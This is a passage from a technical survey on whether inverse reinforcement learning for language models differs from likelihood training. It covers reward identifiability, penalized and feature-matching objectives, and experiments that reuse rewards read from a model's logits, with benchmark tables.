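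Limiting the reward to the agent's position in a grid is a real restriction, because many routes lead to the same square. Cao and colleagues work out when a reward that depends only on the state can explain a given policy. The soft values must satisfy about one equation per state-action pair, with only one unknown per state, so in most environments there is no solution for an arbitrary policy.

In the token tree, a reward that depends only on the prefix can always reproduce a language model's policy. Each token leads to a prefix that no other token leads to, so there are as many unknowns as equations, and a reward for reaching a prefix can replace any reward for choosing a token. MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goal-directedness with variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states of a decision process. A language model's prefix includes the tokens it has chosen,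 so following that advice requires other variables, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer is correct.

Limits on the form of the reward function often restrict the policy less than they seem to. Swamy and colleagues note that developers commonly build a reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing only the final layer so that it outputs a single number. If such a network can represent the log-probability of every text that the policy can write, its reward class excludes no possible policy, and the objection applies again.

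### Simpler rewards

Another reply is that a good reward should be simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Reach the exit" is shorter than a list of the correct turns for every maze. A reward equal to the model's own log-probability is as complicated as the model, so a preference for simplicity would seem to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is harder than it sounds. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any explanation of a policy into a program for the policy itself. A few more lines turn that program into one for any of the three uninformative explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation possible. They also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer, since it must record exactly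 how strong each human bias is in each situation.

In their result, the observer chooses the planner as well as the reward, but the argument also holds when the planner is fixed. If a reward r makes π soft-optimal, a short program can compute π from r by solving the soft value equations, then take the logarithm to get log π. So the shortest description of log π is longer than that of the simplest suitable reward by at most the length of this fixed program, which is negligible for a large model.

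But program length ignores running time. A program that checks a finished sudoku grid is short and fast. A program for the corresponding own-log-probability reward can be nearly as short, but it has to count the ways of completing each partly filled grid, which could take far longer. If complexity includes running time, the checker is much simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider running time in an appendix and conclude that simplicity still can't identify the right explanation. But they count the time needed to run the planner on the reward, which for any explanation includes the time needed to produce the behaviour. They also reject a limit on the reward alone, because the explanation on which the person wants nothing has the simplest reward. Fixing the planner rules out that explanation. Fixing the planner and limiting the computation needed for the reward therefore gives the claim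 content. Learning that a quick test of finished texts explains a model's output would be informative, since most models have no such explanation.

Swamy and colleagues use a gap of this kind to explain why learning a reward model from human preference judgments and then applying reinforcement learning often works better than training directly on those judgments, even though the reward model can't add any information about the preferences. Their preferred hypothesis is that, for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. The first stage learns a simple checker, so reinforcement learning only has to search policies that are optimal for simple checkers. If they are right, the advantage comes from restricting the reward to simple checkers, and the equivalence with likelihood training removes that restriction.

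### Predictions under new conditions

Economists have a practical reason to want the reward as well as the policy. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical patterns in people's behaviour change when the government changes its policies, because people adjust their decisions. Economists can predict this adjustment if they know what people want, but not from the old pattern alone.

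If we observe the same agent under two sets of conditions, we can test whether a reward explains its behavior. Cao and colleagues prove that if the conditions differ enough, at most one reward explains both of the agent's policies, up to an added constant. With n states and three actions, for example, a reward consists of 3n numbers, but the two policies contain 4n independent probabilities. Most pairs of policies therefore have no reward in common.

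The two rewards for the A/B replies show how explanations that fit the same behavior can predict different behavior under new conditions. Suppose the writer has to stop after one token. If only the second token earned a reward, the writer has no reason to prefer A and should choose it with probability 1/2. Under the own-log-probability reward, the writer should still choose A with probability 3/4.

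Other changes distinguish an agent with a reward from a model that merely repeats a pattern. If a new rule forbids A after A, an agent that knows the rule should start with A only half the time under both rewards, because the most valuable reply is no longer available. The same rule can be imposed on a language model by setting the probability of the forbidden token to zero. But this leaves the model's logits for the first token unchanged, so it still starts with A three-quarters of the time, rather than the half implied by the reward attributed to it, and then has to write B.

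One could instead state the rule in the prompt, and a capable model might well adjust. But a different prompt makes every later prefix a different state. An unrestricted reward can take any values on those states, so the reward inferred under the old prompt predicts nothing about behavior under the new one. To get a prediction, we have to assume that some aspect of the reward stays the same across prompts, for example that the writer wants correct answers whatever the instructions say. This assumption restricts the reward class, and experiments can refute it.

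Evidence about a reward can come from sources other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weak. Or she may want Bob to win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is strong. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

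If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find out whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that studying the algorithms inside a neural network could identify goals that behavioural measures miss. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that reading a procedure this way works only if its parts represent what they appear to.

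## The view that inverse reinforcement learning can learn more than likelihood training

The equivalence holds when the reward class is unrestricted, large rewards carry no penalty, and the demonstrations contain every token. On this third view, methods that change these conditions can learn more from the same texts than likelihood training does. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, writes inverse reinforcement learning as the supervised fine-tuning objective plus the constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward model. If the reward model can be any function, the constraint excludes no policy, so any advantage must come from a limit or penalty on the reward, from extra information, or from the way a finite network learns.

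### A penalty on large rewards

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave the reward class unrestricted but penalize large rewards. They start from *distribution matching*, which trains the model to produce each pair of a prefix and a next token as often as the writers do. They measure the mismatch by the χ² divergence, the average squared relative error in these frequencies, and subtract λ times the policy's entropy H(π) from this.

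One can rewrite this problem as the earlier contest between a reward R and a policy π, with an added penalty on the size of the reward. Without a discount, it is

max over R, min over π: E_writers[ΣR] − E_model[ΣR] − λH(π) − ¼ E_writers[ΣR²]

For a fixed reward, the best policy is soft-optimal at temperature λ. The soft values telescope as before, so the first three terms reduce to λ times the average log-probability of the writers' texts. Writing R = λr, dividing by λ and absorbing the factor of ¼ into λ gives a loss to minimize:

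L = Σₜ [ −log π(yₜ | sₜ) + λ r(sₜ, yₜ)² ]

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s followed by a)

Here r is the reward that the logits imply by reward inversion. (The published version multiplies the last V by a discount γ.) Setting λ = 0 leaves ordinary likelihood training. Computing the loss requires only the writers' texts, so training needs no sampling from the model.

For example, suppose the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If V is zero at every prefix, the implied rewards are −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11. Their squares add up to 0.54, so the loss is 1.02 + 0.54λ.

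### What the penalty can change

V did not have to be zero in that example, because the likelihood does not constrain it at any prefix. If V at each prefix is the negative log-probability of the rest of the reply (1.02 at the prompt, 0.33 after the first token and 0.11 after the second), every implied reward becomes zero, and so does the penalty.

More generally, we can choose any value for the prompt and set V(s followed by a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) at each step. This cancels the penalty on every token except the last, where the next value has to be zero. This works because each prefix in the token tree has only one parent. On a road network, several roads may lead into the same junction, and a single value for that junction usually cannot cancel the penalty on all of them.

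The last token leaves a reward of V(x) + log π(y | x). If the prompt x has only one demonstrated reply, we can choose V(x) to cancel this too. If each prefix has its own logits, the penalty then has no effect on the fitted probabilities. Prompts with a single demonstrated reply are common. GSM8K, for instance, gives one written solution for each problem.

If a prompt has several demonstrated replies, V(x) can cancel the remainder for all of them only if the model gives them equal probability. Suppose writers reply with the single token A 90 percent of the time and the single token B 10 percent. Minimizing the loss gives A a probability of 0.87 when λ = 0.1 and 0.78 when λ = 0.5. The penalty flattens the distribution over the demonstrated replies, as expected from its origin in an entropy bonus. Longer replies can spread the implied rewards over many tokens, which makes their squares smaller.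 If the two replies have 100 tokens each and differ from the first token on, λ = 0.5 lowers the probability of A only to 0.898.

Discounting doesn't change the result for a single demonstration, since V can still cancel every term. With several demonstrations, it reduces the influence of late tokens on the remainder. The flattening depends on all finished texts having the same value. If each had its own terminal value, the penalty could always be cancelled. Without a discount, the size of the shared value doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every V leaves each implied reward unchanged.

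How an episode ends can matter more in control tasks than in text generation. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) identifies a bias in methods that assume absorbing states give zero reward, and its corrected method did especially well in environments with such states. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried learned terminal values for text and found no improvement.

For prompts with one demonstration, then, any effect on the model's probabilities has to come from shared parameters. The network has to estimate the negative log-probability of the rest of the reply from the prefix alone, using the same parameters that predict the next token. The penalty therefore adds a second prediction task. This may discourage memorization, but the equivalence does not guarantee that it will.

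### Matching the prefixes that writers reach

Wulfmeier and colleagues also argue that inverse reinforcement learning does more than likelihood training because it matches the states experts visit as well as their actions. For one version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they split the mismatch in frequencies into two terms. The first compares how often the writers and the model reach each prefix, and the second compares their next tokens after the writers' prefixes. The second term is a discounted form of likelihood training, so the first appears to be the added benefit.

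In driving, matching the states a good driver visits is different from matching the driver's actions, because a car that has drifted towards the edge of the road can steer back to those states. But in the token tree, a state is a prefix, which is just a record of earlier choices, so matching prefixes means matching earlier tokens.

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, give the formula needed to make this precise. If tokens can only be appended, a prefix with n generated tokens has discounted frequency (1 − γ)γⁿP, where P is the product of its token probabilities. The factor (1 − γ)γⁿ is the same for the writers and the model, so it cancels when we compare them. Let Dₖ be the average divergence between their next-token probabilities after k generated tokens. The divergence for prefixes of length n is then D₀ + … + Dₙ₋₁. Adding up all lengths, and treating a finished text as a prefix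 that repeats forever, gives

prefix term = Σₖ γᵏ⁺¹ Dₖ

next-token term = Σₖ (1 − γ)γᵏ Dₖ

total = Σₖ γᵏ Dₖ

With γ = 0.9, the weights are:

| Token | Next-token term | Prefix term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| Tenth | 0.039 | 0.349 | 0.387 |

The prefix term is nine times the next-token term at every position, so it adds no new requirement. The two terms sum to the discounted likelihood described earlier. As γ approaches 1, this sum approaches the ordinary likelihood training objective.

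This exact split does not hold for the χ² divergence used in the DeepMind experiments. Other divergences weight errors differently, which can change the result when a model cannot fit the data perfectly. But they still compare products of token probabilities, and without an entropy bonus they all reach their minimum when the model reproduces the writers' distribution.

The divergence can therefore be treated as a training setting. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives ordinary supervised fine-tuning from distribution matching with total variation as the divergence. The derivation ignores the limit that total variation places on the size of the reward. The paper also derives losses from other divergences, which raised win rates after later preference training by up to 4 percentage points. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning raised them by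 up to 6 points.

Cundy and Ermon change the dynamics by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token, so an imperfect model can return to an earlier prefix after a mistake. This makes prefix matching more meaningful, because the same prefix can occur at several steps and its frequency is no longer a simple product of token probabilities. The writers' texts contain no backspaces, so a model that matched them perfectly would never use the action. Cundy and Ermon's method, which also trains on the model's own samples, improved on likelihood training in text generation and arithmetic.

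### Results on language tasks

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and XSUM (short summaries of news articles). They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) and WMT22 (translation, with 285 million English–German examples). They compared likelihood training with the penalized loss and measured diversity by how little a model's outputs resembled one another.

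The T5 models became slightly more accurate with the penalty, most clearly in mathematics, and their outputs became noticeably more diverse. The PaLM 2 model also improved on all three tasks, especially at low sampling temperatures. Adding an entropy bonus to likelihood training did not work as well, because a larger bonus sharply reduced accuracy.

On the WMT22 test set, likelihood training scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. With λ = 0.05, the score was 34.8. As λ rose to 1, the score stayed between 33.7 and 35.7 with no steady trend, so a small penalty was enough for most of the gain.

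Several results suggest that the penalty works mainly by reducing overfitting. Likelihood training overfitted on WMT22. On small subsets of XSUM, the likelihood-trained model's performance fell as training continued, while the penalized model's did not. The gains from the penalty were also larger for small datasets and long target texts. These results fit the analysis above, in which the penalty can affect prompts with one demonstration only through shared parameters.

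*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a parallel result in robotics. It examined a distribution-matching method that had seemed much better than behaviour cloning when learning from a fixed dataset, and showed that the method could reduce to behaviour cloning in this setting. Behaviour cloning with weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, also nearly matched the expert.

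#### Training on the model's own texts

The DeepMind team also tried an *online* version, which adds texts sampled from the model during training. On GSM8K with the smallest T5 model, this made the outputs more diverse but barely improved accuracy. It was also much slower, because sampling a batch of texts took 443 milliseconds on top of the 196 for an update with the penalized loss. An update with likelihood training took 189.

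They attribute the small gain to the fact that appended tokens can't be undone. They tested this in a small artificial world where an agent walks towards a goal and makes the wrong move 10 percent of the time. When the agent could return to its path after a wrong move, online training raised its success rate by more than 11 percent compared with offline training. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. The wrong moves are random, unlike anything in the token dynamics, but the comparison isolates the value of being able to recover.

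#### Rewards and quality scores

The researchers then tested whether the implied rewards tracked the quality of sampled texts. They added up the rewards for each text and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the task's usual score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and score | Online penalized model | Likelihood training |
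|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The rewards were least informative on GSM8K, where the score depends only on the final answer.

Despite the large contrast, likelihood training may still learn something about quality. The total implied reward includes V(x), which likelihood training leaves arbitrary, so comparing totals across prompts adds noise unrelated to the replies. The penalty gives V(x) a definite meaning, which could raise the correlation even if the model's ranking of replies to a single prompt stayed the same. The researchers also found that they needed the online samples, not just the offline penalty, to get consistent correlations on all tasks.

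### When the reward is simpler than the policy

The other main argument for inverse reinforcement learning concerns how hard the reward and the policy are to learn. Swamy and colleagues proved that fitting a reward and then a policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly when the reward and policy classes match. They then looked for when the two results differ in practice.

They trained models to summarize posts, using people's preferences between pairs of summaries. For the offline version, they ran DPO directly on those preferences. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current model, and used DPO to favour the highest-ranked summary over the lowest. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings, but the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

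Sampling from the model could not have supplied new human judgments. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier.

They explain this with the hypothesis described earlier, that checking a text is simpler than producing one. A model whose logits are fit directly has to learn the value of all the continuations of a prefix from examples, whereas a reward model only has to learn what makes a finished text good.

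They also prove that direct training would give the same result as the two-stage method if it could search only the policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards, provided the policy class can represent the solution. But there is no obvious way to impose that limit on logits directly, so in practice the separate reward model imposes it.

Three further experiments support this account to different degrees:

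- Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries, and much larger ones were no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.
- When the task was to write two-word summaries, the advantage of online training shrank to about 1 percentage point. With so few tokens, a policy needs little planning. But such short texts may also leave less room for improvement.
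- When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training had no advantage. Swamy and colleagues reason that a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out. The result could also mean that the reward model was inaccurate, since it could not see the reference for a new prompt.

These experiments used preferences, although Swamy and colleagues argue that the reasoning extends to demonstrations. The reward model also had nearly the same network as the policy, so its design did not force the reward to be simple. The explanation instead assumes that training a large network tends to find simple functions first.

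#### A reward with eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal learned a simple reward from demonstrations. They described each reply by eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own replies using only these numbers, then used it to reward the model for replies that resembled demonstrations. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children.

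With 500 demonstrations, the feature-based method beat the original 3-billion-parameter model in 64.6 percent of decided comparisons, compared with 57.9 percent for likelihood training. With 4,000 demonstrations, likelihood training did better, at 79.0 percent compared with 72.1 percent for the feature-based method. A restricted reward class can do better when data are scarce because there is less to learn, but it cannot represent everything a larger dataset contains. The best result, 85.8 percent, came from likelihood training followed by the feature-based method.

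The helpfulness and harmlessness scores added information from outside the demonstrations. Starting from the original model, maximizing those scores worked as well as the learned reward, with a win rate of 72.4 percent. After likelihood training, maximizing them lowered the win rate to 73.8 percent, but the learned reward raised it. In that case, the demonstrations contributed through the reward because they provided information about how to combine the features.

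### A separate reward network for reasoning

By contrast, *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward network as large as the policy. The network scores every token of a solution to a mathematics or programming problem. As in the reward gradient derived earlier, each update raises the rewards of demonstrated solutions and lowers those of the policy's own solutions. Since the current policy may not be soft-optimal for the current reward, the method weights each sampled solution by exp(total reward) divided by its probability under the policy.

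With an unrestricted reward and perfect optimization, this procedure would maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. The researchers changed it by averaging the token rewards of a solution instead of adding them, which removes the direct effect of length. They also checked the model's answers, counted its correct solutions as extra demonstrations, and trained the policy mainly on correctness, with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1 on the learned reward.

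For each training problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four demonstrations. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| Likelihood training on demonstrations | 20.6 | 25.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Likelihood training, then reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 34.7 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 41.6 |

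Likelihood training made both models worse, but comparing it with rePIRL is unfair because only rePIRL used correctness. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone is a more useful comparison, and rePIRL beat it by 1.8 and 3.2 points. These leads fell to 0.7 and 1.2 points when Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem instead of using one deterministic answer.

For the smaller model, the gain also depended on counting its own correct solutions as demonstrations. Without this step, rePIRL scored 31.7, the same as reinforcement learning on correctness. In another test, a policy trained on the learned reward without the correctness score improved by 13.6 points on one benchmark. The algorithm still uses correctness to sort the solutions that train the reward network.

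Halving the size of the reward network lowered the smaller model's average from 33.5 to 31.8, but in the summarization experiments, small reward models did as well as large ones. Scoring each step of a proof or program may be harder than judging a finished summary.

Another recent method, from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), uses demonstrations that contain answers but no reasoning. It uses these answers only to train a judge, and the model has to find its own reasoning. Ordinary likelihood training cannot be applied to reasoning tokens that nobody demonstrated. The probability of a reference answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so the simple per-token loss no longer applies.

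### Matching features of the continuation

*Energy-based fine-tuning* uses feature matching, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning originally did. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) have the model write several short continuations of a prefix, then pass them through a frozen copy of the model, whose internal activations serve as the features. Training reduces the squared difference between the average features of the model's continuations and the average features of the writer's.

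In practice, each sampled continuation gets a reward for resembling the writer's continuation and a deduction for resembling the other samples, which keeps the model from producing the same continuation every time. If the method also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal solution would be the original model's probability times the exponential of a weighted sum of features. This is the trajectory-level model with a restricted reward, except that the weights can vary by prefix.

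If the features are rich enough, the restriction disappears, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the writers' distribution. For example, when the continuation is one token and each token in the vocabulary has its own feature, the loss is the sum of squared errors in the token probabilities. Likelihood training uses a logarithmic penalty instead, but the same model minimizes both losses.

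Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming problems with solutions. Their best feature-matching run solved 54.8 percent of test problems with deterministic answers, compared with 48.3 percent after likelihood training and 53.5 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing their tests. On programming languages not in the training data, likelihood training lowered the score from 50.6 to 46.5 percent, while feature matching raised it to 52.4 percent.

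Feature matching also achieved a lower likelihood loss on held-out texts than likelihood training did (0.207 compared with 0.289), even though likelihood training minimizes this loss on its training texts. The best feature-matching run included a small likelihood term, but feature matching alone reached about 0.25. The result means that two passes of ordinary training left considerable room for improvement. It gives no reason to think that likelihood is the wrong objective, since the feature-matching model was better by that same measure. On raw program code, the two methods had almost the same held-out loss, but feature matching solved more problems.

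It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. Features from a network with random weights worked only slightly worse, and features from a larger pretrained network worked about equally well, so the benefit may come more from training on the model's own continuations than from what the features represent. The comparison also gave each method two passes over the data, even though each feature-matching update takes longer because the model has to generate text.

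## Whether rewards read out of trained models carry information

Several research groups have computed a reward from a likelihood-trained model's logits, trained the model further on it, and reported better text or more correct answers. These gains are unsurprising if likelihood training learns a reward, but they need another explanation if the equivalence is empty, because the reward contains only what the model had already computed.

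The endogenous reward ranks replies to a single prompt in the same order as the model's probabilities do. Experiments can still show whether those probabilities are higher for better replies, and what happens when training makes likely text even more likely. Some methods also compare two models, such as a finished model and an earlier copy, which can provide information that the finished model's probabilities lack.

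### Judging replies by their probability

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward as a judge, without further training. They took pairs of replies from a benchmark called RM-Bench, where one reply to each prompt is better than the other. A judge is right when it gives the better reply the higher score, so guessing earns 50 percent. (Wulfmeier and colleagues had compared rewards across prompts.)

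The rewards came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table also includes a generative verifier, which is the same model prompted to judge whether a reply is good, and Skywork, a separate reward model trained on preference judgments.

| Percent correct | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
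| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

A reply's probability is a good guide to its quality in chat and safety. In mathematics and code it is only slightly better than guessing, perhaps because a wrong number can look as natural as the right one. On the hard pairs it is no better than guessing, but the same model is right 57.8 percent of the time when asked outright, so the model has some information about quality that a reply's probability does not reflect. The scores don't isolate the effect of likelihood training, because Qwen's developers had trained this model on preferences too.

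The score in this test differs from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues multiply the reward of token t by a weight wₜ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 7 percent per token until it reaches 0.03. In a reply of 300 tokens, the first 49 carry about 65 percent of the total weight. With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel:

Σ wₜ r̂ₜ = α Σ wₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ) + V(s₁) − Σ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁) V(sₜ₊₁)

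Adding 10 to every logit at the second prefix changes no probability, but it lowers this score by 0.7. The weighted reward therefore depends on the overall level of the logits at each prefix, which the probabilities do not reflect and likelihood training does not constrain. Comparing the weighted reward with the weighted log-probabilities alone would show whether these levels help.

The reward also changes with the instructions. On a dataset of preferences from different fields, the reward matched 76.9 percent of academic preferences with a system prompt for academic writing, but only 32.0 percent with a prompt for literature and art. For literary preferences, it matched 63.0 percent with the literary prompt and 57.5 percent with the academic one. Li and colleagues conclude that users can instruct the reward how to judge replies. But ordinary conditional probabilities would show the same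 pattern, since asking for literary writing makes literary replies more likely.

In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three large language models mark the best sentences in 10,000 outputs from a fine-tuned writing model. The marked sentences were slightly less predictable than the rest, with an average log-probability of −1.11 per token compared with −1.08. Picking the most probable sentences in each text found 20.7 percent of the marked ones. In an English example from the paper, the judges marked 5 of 19 lines. If that proportion is typical, picking at random would have found about 26 percent.

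### Training a model on its own probabilities

Rewarding log-probability with little weight on entropy only sharpens the model, but sharpening can still improve a test score.

Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. It gives the right answer 70 percent of the time on 60 of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other 40, for an average of 54 percent. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them raises the average to 57 percent, and always giving the likelier answer raises it to 60 percent. Neither change teaches the model any mathematics, and the second makes it fail the 40 harder questions every time.

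The published results in mathematics fit this account. *Generalist Reward Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the endogenous reward from a frozen copy of itself. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 points on Minerva. In one example, the original model began a solution, then switched to Python code and made up the program's output, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. If such responses are less likely than a direct solution, sharpening will make them rarer.

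This reward could hardly have measured whether the answers were correct, because it depended mostly on how each solution began. During training, each token's weight was 5 percent lower than the previous token's, with no lower limit, so the first 14 tokens carried about half the total weight and everything after the hundredth carried less than 1 percent. A control run with a reward unrelated to the text would show how much of the gain came from the training procedure.

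Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 45,000 mathematics examples. Further training on the log-probability reward raised a Qwen model's average over six benchmarks from 44.1 to 48.9. The average for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose only from 30.9 to 31.9. Sharpening would help the Llama model less if its most likely answers were wrong more often.

Other researchers have rewarded confidence directly, without a theory of inverse reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues cite *Maximizing confidence alone improves reasoning* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025). They also describe TTRL, which samples several answers to a question, groups the ones that agree, and gives higher rewards to larger groups. TTRL sharpens the distribution over final answers, so many different solutions can contribute to the same answer. These methods don't require the model to have inferred anyone's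 goals.

A more direct control, requiring no further training, would be to draw many solutions from the original model, weight each by a power of its probability, and pick one at random according to those weights. With enough samples, this approximates the policy that a log-probability reward is meant to produce. Lowering the sampling temperature takes less compute but is a weaker control, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately.

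#### An early test on dialogue

The first of these experiments, by Hao and colleagues, used the version of the reward with a hard maximum. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on 60,000 pairs of remarks and replies from everyday dialogues. They then trained it further on one million lines from film subtitles, with the replies removed. A second task was to paraphrase questions from the website Quora.

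The table compares their method with two others that used the same extra inputs. Self-training trains the model by likelihood on replies it generated itself. Reward regression trains a network to predict a reply's BLEU score and uses the prediction as a reward.

| Further training | Dialogue (BLEU-4) | Paraphrase (iBLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.69 | 23.27 |
| Self-training | 3.73 | 23.44 |
| Reward regression | 4.18 | 23.27 |
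| Recovered reward | 4.30 | 23.78 |

BLEU-4 measures overlap with a reference reply, and iBLEU also subtracts points for copying the input. The recovered reward did best on both tasks, although the differences are small on a scale of 100. Self-training used the same new inputs and gained almost nothing in dialogue, so the inputs alone do not explain the result.

With a hard maximum, the reward's optimum is just greedy decoding from the original T5 model, so it cannot explain any gain over greedy decoding either. Such a gain must come from the path training took, for example from how shared parameters spread a change across prompts.

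When Hao and colleagues sampled replies from the latest version of the model at every step, training became unstable and the model produced uninformative, meaningless sentences. They got their best results by sampling from a copy that they refreshed only every 5,000 updates. If the reward accurately captured what the writers wanted, training a model harder to maximize it should not lead to meaningless text, though it might if the reward were an imperfect estimate.

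#### Short replies and repetitive ones

Using log-probability as a reward requires deciding how to account for length. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, which favours short replies. They trained four models on this reward. On three benchmarks, the trained models won between 40.3 and 50.6 percent of comparisons with the fine-tuned models they started from, so the reward did not help and usually did harm.

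Wang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, which removes the advantage of short replies but favours predictable padding. Suppose each token of a ten-token reply has probability 0.5. The total log-probability is −6.9 and the average is −0.69. If the model adds 90 repetitive tokens, each with probability 0.99, the total falls slightly to −7.8, but the average rises to −0.08.

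Their writing models behaved much as this calculation suggests. In the cases they examined, training on the average log-probability could make replies wordier and more repetitive. The entropy of the model's next-token choices also fell during training. Language-model judges still scored the model trained this way higher than the fine-tuned one on eight of nine writing benchmarks.

Part of that improvement may have come from extra demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added the dataset's reference text to each group of eight sampled replies, using references from the half of the data they had kept out of fine-tuning. Ordinary likelihood training on both halves would be a fairer comparison.

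### Rewarding the change made by training

The main method in *Beyond Imitation* uses the log-ratio between the finished model, π_final, and its halfway checkpoint, π_half. If training maximizes this reward with a penalty of weight β for moving away from π_final, the ideal result is

p(y | x) ∝ π_final(y | x) · (π_final(y | x) / π_half(y | x))^(1/β)

This policy extrapolates the second half of training. Up to a constant for each prompt, it extends the change in log-probabilities from that half by a further 1/β times its size. With β = 1, this doubles the change.

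Extrapolation can favour different replies from sharpening. The table shows both for three possible replies, using the same penalty weights.

| Reply | Halfway | Final | Extrapolated, β = 1 | Extrapolated, β = 1/2 | Sharpened, β = 1 | Sharpened, β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

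Sharpening favours B, the most likely reply. Extrapolation favours A, whose probability was rising.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes many answers written by language models. They then applied reinforcement learning using the same prompts and a method they call Dense-Path REINFORCE. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned models. Two alternative methods, SPIN and GSIL, also learn from demonstrations and the model's own replies. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions.

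| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Log-probability only | Log-ratio, paid at the end | Log-ratio, paid per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 56.7 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4 | 53.3 | 44.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 54.8 | 40.3 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

Across this and two other benchmarks, the per-token version won between 55.2 and 66.8 percent of comparisons. Sharpening is a poor explanation, because the log-probability reward sharpens the output distribution and still lost. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature of both models on one benchmark, and the new model kept its advantage at every temperature they tried. If it were only a lower-temperature copy of the fine-tuned model, its advantage should have shrunk at low temperatures.

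Extrapolation explains the result without any hidden goal. The change between the two copies came from the demonstrations, so moving further in that direction may improve the model for the same reason that more training would. The method worked best with a checkpoint from about halfway through fine-tuning. A checkpoint near the end differs too little from the final model to provide a clear direction, while an early one produces large, noisy rewards.

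One could test this explanation by fine-tuning for longer, or by adding 1/β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities to the final model's logits at each token. The second method needs no reinforcement learning, but it only approximates the formula above because it extrapolates each token separately.

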